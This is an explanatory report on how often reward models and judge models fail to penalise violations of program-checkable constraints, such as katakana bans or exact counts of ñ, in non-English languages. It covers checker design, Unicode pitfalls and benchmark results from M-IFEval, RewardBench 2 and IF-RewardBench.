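# How reliably reward models check verifiable constraints in languages other than English

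## What is a reward model, and what makes a constraint checkable?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better. They then use its scores in place of human ratings, either to train a language model (called the policy) or to choose which of several answers to show the user.

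Much of what users want from an answer is a matter of taste, such as a warmer tone or a clearer explanation, but a short program can check whether an answer follows some instructions, such as to avoid accents or to use the letter ñ exactly five times. This report covers how often reward models fail to penalise violations of such instructions in languages other than English.

Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *M-IFEval*, a test of instruction following in French, Japanese and Spanish. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to introduce an instrument from traditional African music without using any katakana, the script that Japanese uses mainly for foreign words. The answer, about a drum called the djembe, reads well and even spells the drum's name in hiragana, the other Japanese syllabary, instead of the usual katakana. But its first word, アフリカ (Africa), is in katakana,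 as are リズム (rhythm) and コミュニケーション (communication) later on.

A program that goes through this answer character by character stops at the first one and reports a violation. A reward model returns a number, say 2.3. Nobody can tell from the number whether the katakana lowered it. (The 2.3 is invented: Dussolle and colleagues tested the policy, and no reward model scored the drum answer.)

### From preference pairs to a single score

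A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that these labels can come from people, a known correct solution or another language model.

To turn such pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the stronger answer wins more often but not always. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

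P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is about 1.17, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction by a larger amount.

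Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that only differences between scores matter. This will be important below for deciding what counts as an error.

The pair also shows that A won, but not why. If B was duller than A and also contained a forbidden letter, the loss falls whether the model separates their scores based on the dullness or the letter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this compression of all qualities into one number as a limit of the Bradley-Terry model, along with its inability to represent ties and a tendency to score longer answers higher.

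### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The standard reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs a single number. To build one, developers take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. This layer converts the network's internal state at the last token (a chunk of text, often part of a word) into that number. The whole answer goes through the network once. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), these models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar material.

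Generative reward models keep the ability to produce text. In *GRAM* (2025), the model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts a label such as "A", and the probability of that label is the score. Other models write a critique first and derive the score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents human preference data in several languages, describes one of these. Training failed when it started from an ordinary chat model and succeeded only when it started from a related model that reasons before it responds.

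A judge model is simpler still, since it is a general language model given a prompt. Under a well-known prompt that Lambert reprints, the model must act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and finish with a verdict for one answer, the other, or a tie. Lambert uses "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" more or less interchangeably. Here, "reward model" means a model that has learned from preference data to score answers, "judge model" means one that works from instructions alone, and "grader" covers both.

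One can ask a judge model a narrow yes-or-no question about a checkable instruction, such as whether an answer contains katakana. A scalar reward model outputs a single number, which must reflect accuracy and style as well as compliance with the instruction.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, even if it violates a constraint. The policy does not change.

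In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from a frozen copy of an earlier version, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing too hard for its scores can make the answers worse.

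Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one such algorithm. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The arithmetic for an answer that violates a constraint is in a later section.

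In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the reward instead of a trained model, for instance by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result. GRPO works with either source. For an instruction like "no katakana", a developer can therefore use a program's check or a reward model's score, and the choice depends partly on how reliable the score is.

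### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the format in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, with a benchmark called IFEval. They wanted to measure how well models follow instructions without paying human raters or trusting another model's opinion, so they limited the test to what they call verifiable instructions. A simple, interpretable and deterministic program can check from the response whether the model complied with such an instruction. The instruction is a checkable constraint, and the program is its checker.

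IFEval has 25 types of checkable constraint. Some set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others forbid commas or certain words, require a letter to appear a given number of times, or require the whole response to be in lowercase or in JSON, a data format. Zhou and colleagues made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three constraints to a basic request. They used a language model to remove contradictory combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to vary the phrasing, then edited the results by hand.

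Their counterexample is "write with a funny tone". Sensible people can disagree about whether an answer did that, and no program can settle the disagreement. A single prompt often contains both kinds of request. In one IFEval prompt, the model has to invent a funny name for a new time zone and repeat the request word for word before answering. A program can compare the repeated request with the original, but it can't determine whether "Timey-Wimey 5:28" is funny.

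Checkers also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are verifiable in every case. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison can fail because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The checker then reports a violation where most readers would see none. Zhou and colleagues therefore give every response two scores. The strict score checks the text as written. The loose score also checks versions without the asterisks, the first line or the last line, in all combinations, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bolded sentence, but it can also accept an answer that broke a word limit, since removing the first line makes it shorter.

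Checkers can also contain ordinary programming errors. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of its own checkers, in which a judge model re-examined near-misses and the researchers confirmed each discrepancy by hand. One bug, a function that read the first answer tag in a response instead of the last, had affected more than 7,500 scored rows. A constraint is therefore checkable if a correctly written program can decide whether a response meets it. Writing such a program for letters and scripts outside English takes more care than one might expect, and most tests of this kind still centre on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese-English benchmark.

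### What counts as a miss

A grader misses a violation when it fails to penalise it. A scalar reward model gives each answer a score, not a verdict of pass or fail. Bradley-Terry training determines the differences between scores but not their absolute level, so a score of 2.3 or −0.3 doesn't by itself show whether an answer passes. A miss can therefore be identified only by comparison, when the model scores a violating answer higher than an otherwise similar answer that complies.

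The definition specifies "otherwise similar" responses because other differences in quality can matter more than the constraint. For example, a reward model is not clearly wrong to rank an accurate answer with one stray katakana word above a compliant answer about the wrong drum.

A judge model that outputs yes or no either passes or fails each answer, so the natural measure is its false-acceptance rate, the share of answers that violate the constraint but still pass.

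A small example with invented figures illustrates both measures. Suppose a policy has written five compliant answers to the katakana prompt, and an editor makes a copy of each that differs only in a few words of katakana.

| Answer | Katakana (checker) | Reward model's score | Judge model: does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | none | 1.4 | yes |
| 1b | present | 0.6 | no |
| 2a | none | 0.9 | yes |
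| 2b | present | 1.1 | yes |
| 3a | none | 2.6 | yes |
| 3b | present | 2.3 | yes |
| 4a | none | 0.2 | no |
| 4b | present | −0.3 | no |
| 5a | none | 0.5 | yes |
| 5b | present | 0.4 | yes |

The reward model ranks the violating twin first only in pair 2, so it misses one violation in five, or 20%. The judge model passes 2b, 3b and 5b, which gives a false-acceptance rate of three in five, or 60%. The first percentage measures ranking errors within pairs and the second measures how often violating responses are accepted, so they don't show that the reward model is three times as reliable.

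No cut-off score separates the compliant answers from the violating ones, because the scores mostly reflect how good each pair is in other respects. A cut-off of 1.0, for example, accepts two violating answers (2b and 3b) and rejects three compliant ones. For the same reason, the apparent miss rate depends on which answers are compared. If each violating answer is compared with every compliant one instead of only its twin, the violating answer scores higher in 10 of the 25 comparisons. This doubles the apparent miss rate to 40%, although the reward model hasn't changed.

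Some scalar models learn from yes/no labels. One in *RLBFF* (2025) was trained on labels that mark an answer "yes" if all three annotators found it mostly or perfectly helpful. But an answer can be helpful enough to get a "yes" and still use katakana when the prompt forbids it.

A judge model that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, so that rate is informative only alongside the false-rejection rate, which is one in five in the table (4a). Real judge models make both kinds of error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined wrong verdicts on single criteria in research and coding tasks and found two main patterns. Sometimes the judge model treated a partly met criterion as fully met, which is how it might accept an answer with "hardly any" katakana. At other times it added requirements that the criterion did not contain. Models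 with similar overall scores often failed on different items, and some were consistently stricter than others.

Published tests of reward models rarely use pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet the constraint. For the instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues compiled 160 prompts with constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", each with one compliant answer and three violating ones. Checkers sorted the answers, and the researchers confirmed by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the compliant answer worse in other ways. A reward model succeeds on a prompt only if it prefers the compliant answer to all three others, so guessing yields 25%. This scoring makes a reward model look worse than its miss rate in single comparisons would suggest. If it missed 20% of violations in single comparisons, and the three comparisons were independent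 (they are not quite, since they share the compliant answer), it would get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the prompts right.

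## How does a program check letters, accents and scripts outside English?

To count how often graders miss violations, researchers usually rely on a checker to identify which answers violate the constraint. If the checker is wrong, a grader that judged the answer correctly can appear to have missed a violation. This risk is small for most letter constraints in English, where one line of code can find the letter u. In French, Spanish or Japanese, the programmer first has to decide what counts as an accent, a letter or a script, and a computer may store the same visible letter in more than one way.

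### Letters and scripts in M-IFEval

Dussolle and colleagues chose French, Spanish and Japanese for M-IFEval because their team included one native speaker of each. Each speaker removed the IFEval constraints that didn't suit their language. The Japanese version leaves out the constraints on capital letters, which Japanese doesn't have, and on word count, which is hard to define in a language written without spaces.

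Each speaker then added constraints specific to their language. These had to be easy for a native speaker to follow and simple enough for a program to check by searching the text. Each speaker also wrote the checkers and prepared the prompts by selecting and editing drafts from a language model. This produced 235 prompts in French, 115 in Spanish and 172 in Japanese, each with one to three constraints.

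Dussolle and colleagues gave the prompts to eight models, four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table lists the eight models' average strict score on each of the 22 language-specific constraints.

| Language | Constraint | Prompts | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Use ñ a given number of times | 4 | 0.0% |
| Spanish | Use ü a given number of times | 4 | 15.6% |
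| Spanish | Use at least or at most N accented words | 8 | 79.7% |
| Spanish | Include an exclamation | 4 | 96.9% |
| Spanish | Include a question | 4 | 100.0% |
| French | Do not use œ or ç | 11 | 60.2% |
| French | Do not use accents | 10 | 63.8% |
| French | Address the reader informally | 11 | 90.9% |
| French | Add the correct accents to a text | 7 | 98.2% |
| French | Do not use Arabic numerals | 12 | 100.0% |
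| Japanese | Do not use katakana | 7 | 14.3% |
| Japanese | Follow all kanji (Chinese characters) with their reading | 12 | 14.6% |
| Japanese | End every sentence the same way | 7 | 33.9% |
| Japanese | Do not use hiragana | 7 | 35.7% |
| Japanese | Use only hiragana | 7 | 48.2% |
| Japanese | Use only katakana | 6 | 60.4% |
| Japanese | End exactly N sentences on a noun | 7 | 64.3% |
| Japanese | Use at least or at most N kanji | 7 | 75.0% |
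| Japanese | Use at least or at most N characters | 7 | 89.3% |
| Japanese | Write all numbers in kanji | 7 | 91.1% |
| Japanese | Do not use Japanese full stops | 7 | 92.9% |
| Japanese | Include a numbered list of N items | 7 | 96.4% |

Some of these percentages come from few answers. The 0.0% for ñ is 32 failures in 32 answers, the 14.3% for katakana is 8 successes in 56, and the 60.2% for œ and ç is 53 in 88. Even if the 32 ñ answers were independent, a true compliance rate of 9% would produce 32 failures about one time in twenty. The actual uncertainty is larger because eight models answered the same four prompts, so the answers are not independent.

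Models can add missing accents to a French text almost perfectly (98.2%), but they often fail to leave accents out when asked. When asked for a scene without accents, OpenAI's o1 Mini dropped them from "mysteres", "energie" and "theorie" but kept them in "écrit", "échangent" and "idées". A grader could easily overlook the few remaining accents in an answer like this and conclude that it follows the instruction.

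Models did worse on exact counts. Asked for nine words containing ñ in a text about mobile phones, o1 produced two, "años" and "desempeñado". Dussolle and colleagues contrast such failures with models' high scores on English instructions like using the letter c at least 60 times. I don't think the comparison is fair to Spanish, because a model can reach a minimum by writing more but has to plan for an exact number of a rare letter. A fairer English comparison would be something like exactly nine words containing q.

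*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives newer figures for English. It tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on 36 types of checkable constraint, one of which bans a letter of medium frequency. When a prompt contained a single constraint, the models complied 70.7% of the time, averaged over all types. Compliance with the letter ban, unlike most other types, did not fall as prompts added more constraints. The 70.7% average is only a loose benchmark for the katakana result because it also covers tasks as different as word counts and logic grids. Avoiding katakana is also more restrictive than avoiding one letter, because many everyday Japanese words are normally written with it.

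M-IFEval tested eight models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced, so its results are better evidence of which constraints are hard than of how often current models fail. They are also weak evidence for ranking models. On the Spanish-specific constraints, o1 scored 75.0% and Anthropic's Sonnet 66.7%, a difference of two answers out of 24. The gap between kinds of constraint is clearer. In Japanese, o1 met 84.8% of the constraints taken from IFEval but only 61.4% of the Japanese-specific ones.

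### Adapting constraints to more languages

Other benchmarks cover many more languages but deal with letters and scripts in less detail. In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) translated IFEval's 541 English prompts into 29 other languages. They started with Google Translate, had professional translators correct the results, and replaced names, places and customs with local ones. They changed the constraints on capital letters for Chinese. They also say that such constraints don't apply to Greek, which is wrong because Greek has both capital and small letters.

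*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept 490 of the 541 prompts for 14 South Asian languages. Their scripts have no capitals either, but it kept the capitals constraint and added "Respond in English." to the prompt. A Hindi prompt may therefore ask for an English answer in capitals. The checker still works, but the item now also tests whether the model can switch languages. For Hindi, compliance on these items was 28 percentage points below English, compared with 11 to 16 points for the other kinds of constraint, and some models answered in Hindi.

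Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MAXIFE*, wrote 47 instruction types and translated them into 22 languages besides English. None concerns accents, scripts or particular letters, but the checkers do differ by language. They count words by the spaces between them in French or Malay, count characters in Chinese and Japanese, and use special character ranges for Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. A limit of 80 words in French becomes a limit of 80 characters in Japanese, which allows a much shorter text. Keyword checks also allow for plurals, repeated words or suffixes, depending on the language, so a ban on "cat" covers "cats".

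MAXIFE also gives partial credit. An answer with one banned word gets 0.7 out of 1, and one that uses a word four times instead of exactly three gets 0.9. Liu and colleagues also report a strict score, which turns everything below 1 into 0, and only this score measures whether an answer complied.

A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks 15 of the 47 types, such as tone and style. The reported consistency between its scores and human ratings is 97.3% in English, 95.2% in Malay and 94.6% in Zulu. But these figures appear to compare average scores, not verdicts on individual answers, so the judge model and the human raters could still disagree about many answers. For GPT-4o's English answers, the human ratings averaged 95.3% and the judge model's averaged 96.4%, and the reported consistency of 98.9% is the first average divided by the second.

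Compliance was lower in languages with less training data in all three benchmarks. In Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 90.3% in English, 82.4% in both Arabic and Chinese, and 62.3% in Yoruba. The gap is smaller for the newer models in IndicIFEval. On the 321 prompts available in every language, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 90.0% across the 14 languages and 95.3% in English, under loose scoring. But IndicIFEval has no constraints of its own on scripts or numerals, which Jayakumar and colleagues leave to future work, so its results don't show whether a newer model would do better at avoiding katakana.

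### How translation breaks a constraint

Some of the gap between languages comes from the test itself. An IFEval item consists of a prompt and a set of values for the checker, such as a keyword and a number. If a translation system handles the two separately, they may no longer match. For example, if an English prompt requires the word "sneaker" ten times, the Spanish prompt might ask for "zapatilla" while the checker looks for "tenis", another word for the same shoe. A model that writes "zapatilla" ten times has done what the user asked but fails the check.

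Jayakumar and colleagues give other examples of this. One English prompt asks for a haiku containing both "mom" and "mother", but the Hindi translation used the same word for both, so a model could meet two requirements with one word. Another prompt asks for a German translation without the word "heute" (today). The translation system turned "heute" into Hindi too, so the prompt banned a Hindi word that was unlikely to appear in a German sentence anyway.

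Zeng and colleagues measured the effect by comparing machine-translated and localised versions of the same items in five languages. They report that machine-translated items understate accuracy by 7 to 22%, but most of the results they discuss in detail show smaller differences. The differences were minimal for Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models met every constraint on an average of 22.13% of prompts with localised items and 19.77% with machine-translated ones, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Yoruba, the gap was 7.1%. It is plausible that machine translation lowers measured accuracy, since a broken item usually makes a correct answer fail, but the 7 to 22% range can't be used to correct scores in every language.

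IndicIFEval reduces the problem by translating each keyword first, inserting it into the English prompt and only then translating the whole prompt. A program checks that the keyword is still in the translation, and a native speaker reviews the result. Reviewers still had to correct some keywords, from 5 of 200 in Malayalam and Urdu to 61 of 200 in Sanskrit. For a second set of prompts, Jayakumar and colleagues started with existing texts that already met a constraint, such as using a word exactly twice, and had a language model write a prompt to match. This guarantees that a natural text can satisfy the constraint.

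### Worked example: counting é

Even when a constraint is translated correctly, a program can check it wrongly because of how text is stored. Computers store text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Unicode allows two ways of storing é, and they look the same on the screen.

| Form of é | Code points | Matches for é as one code point | Matches for plain e |
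|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | U+00E9 | 1 | 0 |
| Decomposed | U+0065 (e), U+0301 (combining acute accent) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a prompt asks for é exactly three times, and the answer contains "café", "thé" and "blé", with the last é in decomposed form. A simple search for U+00E9 finds only two and reports a violation, although the answer complies. If a prompt instead bans accents and the checker searches for a list of composed letters, it misses a decomposed é and accepts an answer that breaks the rule.

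Normalisation converts equivalent Unicode sequences to one standard form. Form NFC combines a letter and its accent where a single code point exists for the pair, and form NFD splits them. To count every é, however it is encoded, the program converts both the answer and the é it is looking for to NFC. To enforce a ban on accents, it can convert the answer to NFD and look for combining marks, so the programmer doesn't have to list every accented letter.

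But NFD also splits other letters, turning ñ into n plus a tilde and ç into c plus a cedilla. One M-IFEval prompt allows at most five "palabras con tilde", which in Spanish means words with an acute accent. A checker that counts every word with a combining mark would wrongly include "año", because Spanish treats ñ as a separate letter. In French, the programmer has to decide whether a ban on accents covers ç. Neither form splits œ, so a checker has to search for it separately.

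Normalisation doesn't always leave one code point per letter. Yoruba uses ẹ́, an e with a dot below and an acute accent, which takes up two code points even after conversion to NFC because Unicode has no single code point for it. A program that counts code points as letters therefore gets the length wrong. Most French and Spanish text online uses composed letters, so these errors are probably rare there, but they are a more serious concern for languages like Yoruba.

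### Worked example: finding katakana

A program can't reliably enforce a ban on katakana just by checking for characters in Unicode's Katakana block (U+30A0 to U+30FF). The block also contains the long-vowel mark ー (U+30FC), which occurs in hiragana words too, and the middle dot ・ (U+30FB), which Japanese writers often use as a bullet point. It doesn't include half-width katakana, an older set of narrow katakana letters.

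A better test uses the script that Unicode assigns to each character. Unicode assigns ア to Katakana, but ー and ・ to "Common", the label for characters that several scripts share.

| Text | Contains katakana letters? | Test by block | Test by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| アフリカ (Africa) | yes | violation | violation |
| らーめん (ramen, in hiragana) | no | violation (wrong) | passes |
| ・ as a bullet point | no | violation (wrong) | passes |
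| ｱﾌﾘｶ (Africa, half-width) | yes | passes (wrong) | violation |

The script test can ignore the long-vowel mark and still detect a katakana word, because the word also contains ordinary katakana letters. But if the constraint is "use only katakana", the same test would wrongly reject コーヒー (coffee), because its two long-vowel marks belong to "Common". For that constraint the programmer needs another Unicode property, Script_Extensions, which lists both hiragana and katakana as scripts that use the mark.

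The block test's errors would mainly affect models that try to comply. A model can avoid katakana by spelling loanwords in hiragana, but many loanwords have long vowels. If the model keeps the long-vowel mark, the checker reports a violation even though the model followed the instruction. These errors could make a policy's compliance rate look lower than it is. Correcting them would not change the result for o1's answer about the djembe, which contains real katakana letters.

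### What a checker's verdict is worth

A correct program can still test something slightly different from what the user asked. M-IFEval describes its ñ constraint as requiring the letter to appear N times, but the prompt given to o1 requires nine words that contain it. A word like "ñoño" has two ñs but counts as only one word. o1 failed on either reading.

The answer that Dussolle and colleagues print as a failure breaks the limit of five accented words only if repetitions count. By a direct count, it has six accented words, but "cómo" appears twice, so only five are different. In their explanation, they count five and call that one too many, although the prompt allowed five. A program applies its counting rule consistently, but somebody has to choose the rule and state it in the prompt.

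Checker errors also distort a grader's measured reliability. Suppose a checker marks 50 Japanese answers as violations, and five of them comply but contain a hiragana word with a long-vowel mark. A judge model that makes no mistakes would accept those five, so its measured false-acceptance rate would be 10% when the true rate is zero. Conversely, if a checker overlooks half-width katakana, a judge model that correctly rejects an answer containing it will appear to have rejected a compliant one.

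A program also checks only whether an answer meets the constraint, not whether it is good. For a request for a joke in Swahili, Zeng and colleagues mark as correct an answer that, in their translation, is about merging the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday. The answer is in Swahili, but it is hard to see a joke in it. So when a reward model prefers an answer that fails the check, this shows a mistake only if the two answers are otherwise similar.

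For a narrow property such as the presence of a katakana letter, a checker that handles these cases is still a better source of ground truth than another model's output. Anyone can inspect the code and find the character that caused a result. Researchers can catch many remaining errors by reading the answers on which the checker and the grader disagree, which include every apparent miss. Finding violations that both overlook also requires reading a sample of the answers that both accepted.

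## How well do reward models detect violated constraints in existing tests?

The simplest way to test a reward model is to give it one compliant and one violating answer to the same prompt and record which one it scores higher. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts from IFEval in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Language models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and IFEval's checkers marked every answer correct or incorrect. The researchers then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model.

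The best grader, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward, chose the correct answer in 64% of the pairs, and the worst in 54%. Guessing would give 50%, and a baseline that looks only at length got 52%. Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, got 58%, although it got 86% on pairs of answers to maths problems.

These graders preferred the violating answer in 36% to 46% of single comparisons. Some of those errors may not be failures to detect the violation, because the paired answers could also differ in quality. The graders date from 2024, and both the tests and the models have changed a lot since then.

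### Precise instruction following in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues controlled for quality more carefully in the 160 prompts of RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following section. They added constraints from IFBench, a newer benchmark in the style of IFEval, to real user prompts. The same model wrote all four answers to each prompt, one that met the constraint and three that violated it, which kept their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints strict enough to spoil an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

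In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and for an emoji at the end of every sentence. One of the violating answers explains the meaning well but puts emojis only at the end of the last sentence.

The table gives the share of prompts on which each grader ranked the right answer first. It covers some of the 21 top graders that Malik and colleagues list, and includes two other parts of the benchmark. The Safety part tests whether a grader ranks the right response to a potentially harmful request first, and the Focus part tests whether it ranks an answer to the user's question above answers to slightly different questions.

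| Grader | Type | Precise instruction following | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 66.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge model | 61.9% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge model | 57.5% | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | judge model | 54.4% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge model | 41.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | reward model | 41.9% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
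| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 37.2% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 35.0% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Eighteen of the 21 graders score between 35% and 55% on precise instruction following, where guessing gives 25%. Every one of them scores lower on this part than on the benchmark's other five. A likely reason is that an answer that breaks a constraint may differ from a compliant one by a few characters, while an answer to the wrong question is wrong throughout. The format can't explain the gap, because Safety and Focus also have one right answer among four.

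Skywork's 66.3% means that it ranked a violating answer first on 54 of the 160 prompts. On each of those prompts, one to three violating answers outscored the compliant one, so Skywork got between 11% and 34% of pairwise comparisons wrong. For a grader that scores 41.9%, the same calculation gives 19% to 58%. With only 160 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so Skywork's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

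Malik and colleagues also trained reward models themselves, varying the base model and the preference data. Replacing a base model of 8 billion parameters with one of 70 billion raised the average over all six parts of the benchmark by three or four points, but it did not raise the scores on constraints. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 44.4% on constraints at the smaller size and 41.9% at the larger one, and those built on Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 38.8% and 36.9%. These differences amount to three or four prompts, so they don't show that larger models are worse.

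More varied preference data helped one base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 31.9% when trained on either of two datasets alone and 44.4% when trained on both. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the combined data did no better than the better of the two datasets. That better dataset's roughly 270,000 labels come from GPT-4o, which itself scores only 33.1% on precise instruction following, according to published results reprinted in *VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting judge models. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's preferences may therefore learn little about constraints.

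### Overlooking a violation or giving it little weight

A grader can get a low score even when it detects the violation. A judge model may still prefer the answer that violates the constraint for other reasons, especially if it is prompted only to pick the better answer.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge model on 60 of the 160 prompts. The model chose the compliant answer on 45.0% of them without any guidance, 56.7% when it first wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and 76.1% when the researchers gave it a general guide to judging this kind of case.

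DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written that guide beforehand from the other 100 prompts and their correct answers, so it could include the hint that compliance decides these cases. A judge model in ordinary use has no such hint, so 76.1% probably overstates how well it would do. Still, the jump suggests that many of the original errors came from giving compliance too little weight. The weaker Qwen3-8B improved less with the guide, from 30.0% to 42.8%.

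Newer judge models do better on RewardBench 2 even without a guide of this kind. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on all 160 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash chose the compliant answer on 79.4% and GPT-5 mini on 71.3%. In the same run, Skywork's reward model got 64.4%, close to its published score. Progress is less clear among scalar reward models. *Skill-RM* (2026), which compares graders on several benchmarks, still ranks that Skywork model first among the scalar models it lists, with 84.1% on RewardBench 2 overall.

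### How IF-RewardBench tests graders

Most RewardBench 2 prompts of this kind are simple requests with one constraint attached. Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench to cover more complex cases. Its 842 instructions contain more than five constraints each on average, including style and role-play constraints that no program can check. Some constraints come from earlier turns of a conversation or from a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

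Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 answers, and the same model wrote all the answers to any one instruction. Two people judged each answer against each constraint, and a third settled disagreements and checked a sample of the rest. For about a quarter of the instructions, which came from benchmarks with their own checkers, Wen and colleagues used the checkers' results instead.

They then formed preference pairs, counting one answer as better only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. For example, an answer that meets constraints 1 and 2 beats one that meets only constraint 1, but isn't ranked against one that meets only constraint 3. Annotators removed pairs in which the answers clearly differed in quality or style. This left 9,145 pairs. The better answer was the longer one in 49% of them, so favouring longer answers doesn't help a grader.

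The benchmark has two tasks. In constraint assessment, the judge model receives a checklist of the constraints and decides whether the answer meets each one. The answer's score is the share of constraints it passes. Overall assessment, the only task reward models can do, uses no checklist. A reward model scores each answer as a whole, while a judge model compares answers in pairs. Wen and colleagues convert these comparisons into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

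### F1 and Kendall correlation

Wen and colleagues measure how well a judge model detects violations with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge model reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score can't be converted into a false-acceptance rate, the share of violations a judge model misses, because two models with the same F1 can have different rates. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 violations. One judge model reports 16, of which 12 are real, so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. It misses eight violations, a false-acceptance rate of 40%. Another reports 25, of which 15 are real, so its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is also 0.67. It misses five violations,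 a false-acceptance rate of 25%.

Wen and colleagues also report F1 for the constraints that an answer meets, but a judge model can score high on this measure without detecting any violations. The answers meet about 75% of all constraints, so a judge that approved everything would get roughly 0.85. Qwen 3 32B gets 0.853, while its F1 for violations is 0.336.

For rankings, they use Kendall correlation, which compares the order of the answers in each pair with the human order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are reversed, then without ties

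τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A grader that orders 8 of 10 pairs correctly and reverses 2 has a correlation of 0.6. A perfect grader has a correlation of 1, and a grader that guesses has a correlation of about 0. Wen and colleagues use a variant called τ_b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

### Reward models fall well behind on whole answers

The table shows results from both tasks alongside the same graders' scores on RewardBench 2, as Wen and colleagues measured them. A dash means they report no result.

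| Grader | F1 for violations | Kendall, constraint by constraint | Kendall, whole answers | RewardBench 2, precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 71.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 68.1% |
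| Qwen 3 32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 | 38.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.133 | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | – | 0.124 | 38.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | – | 0.040 | 34.4% |

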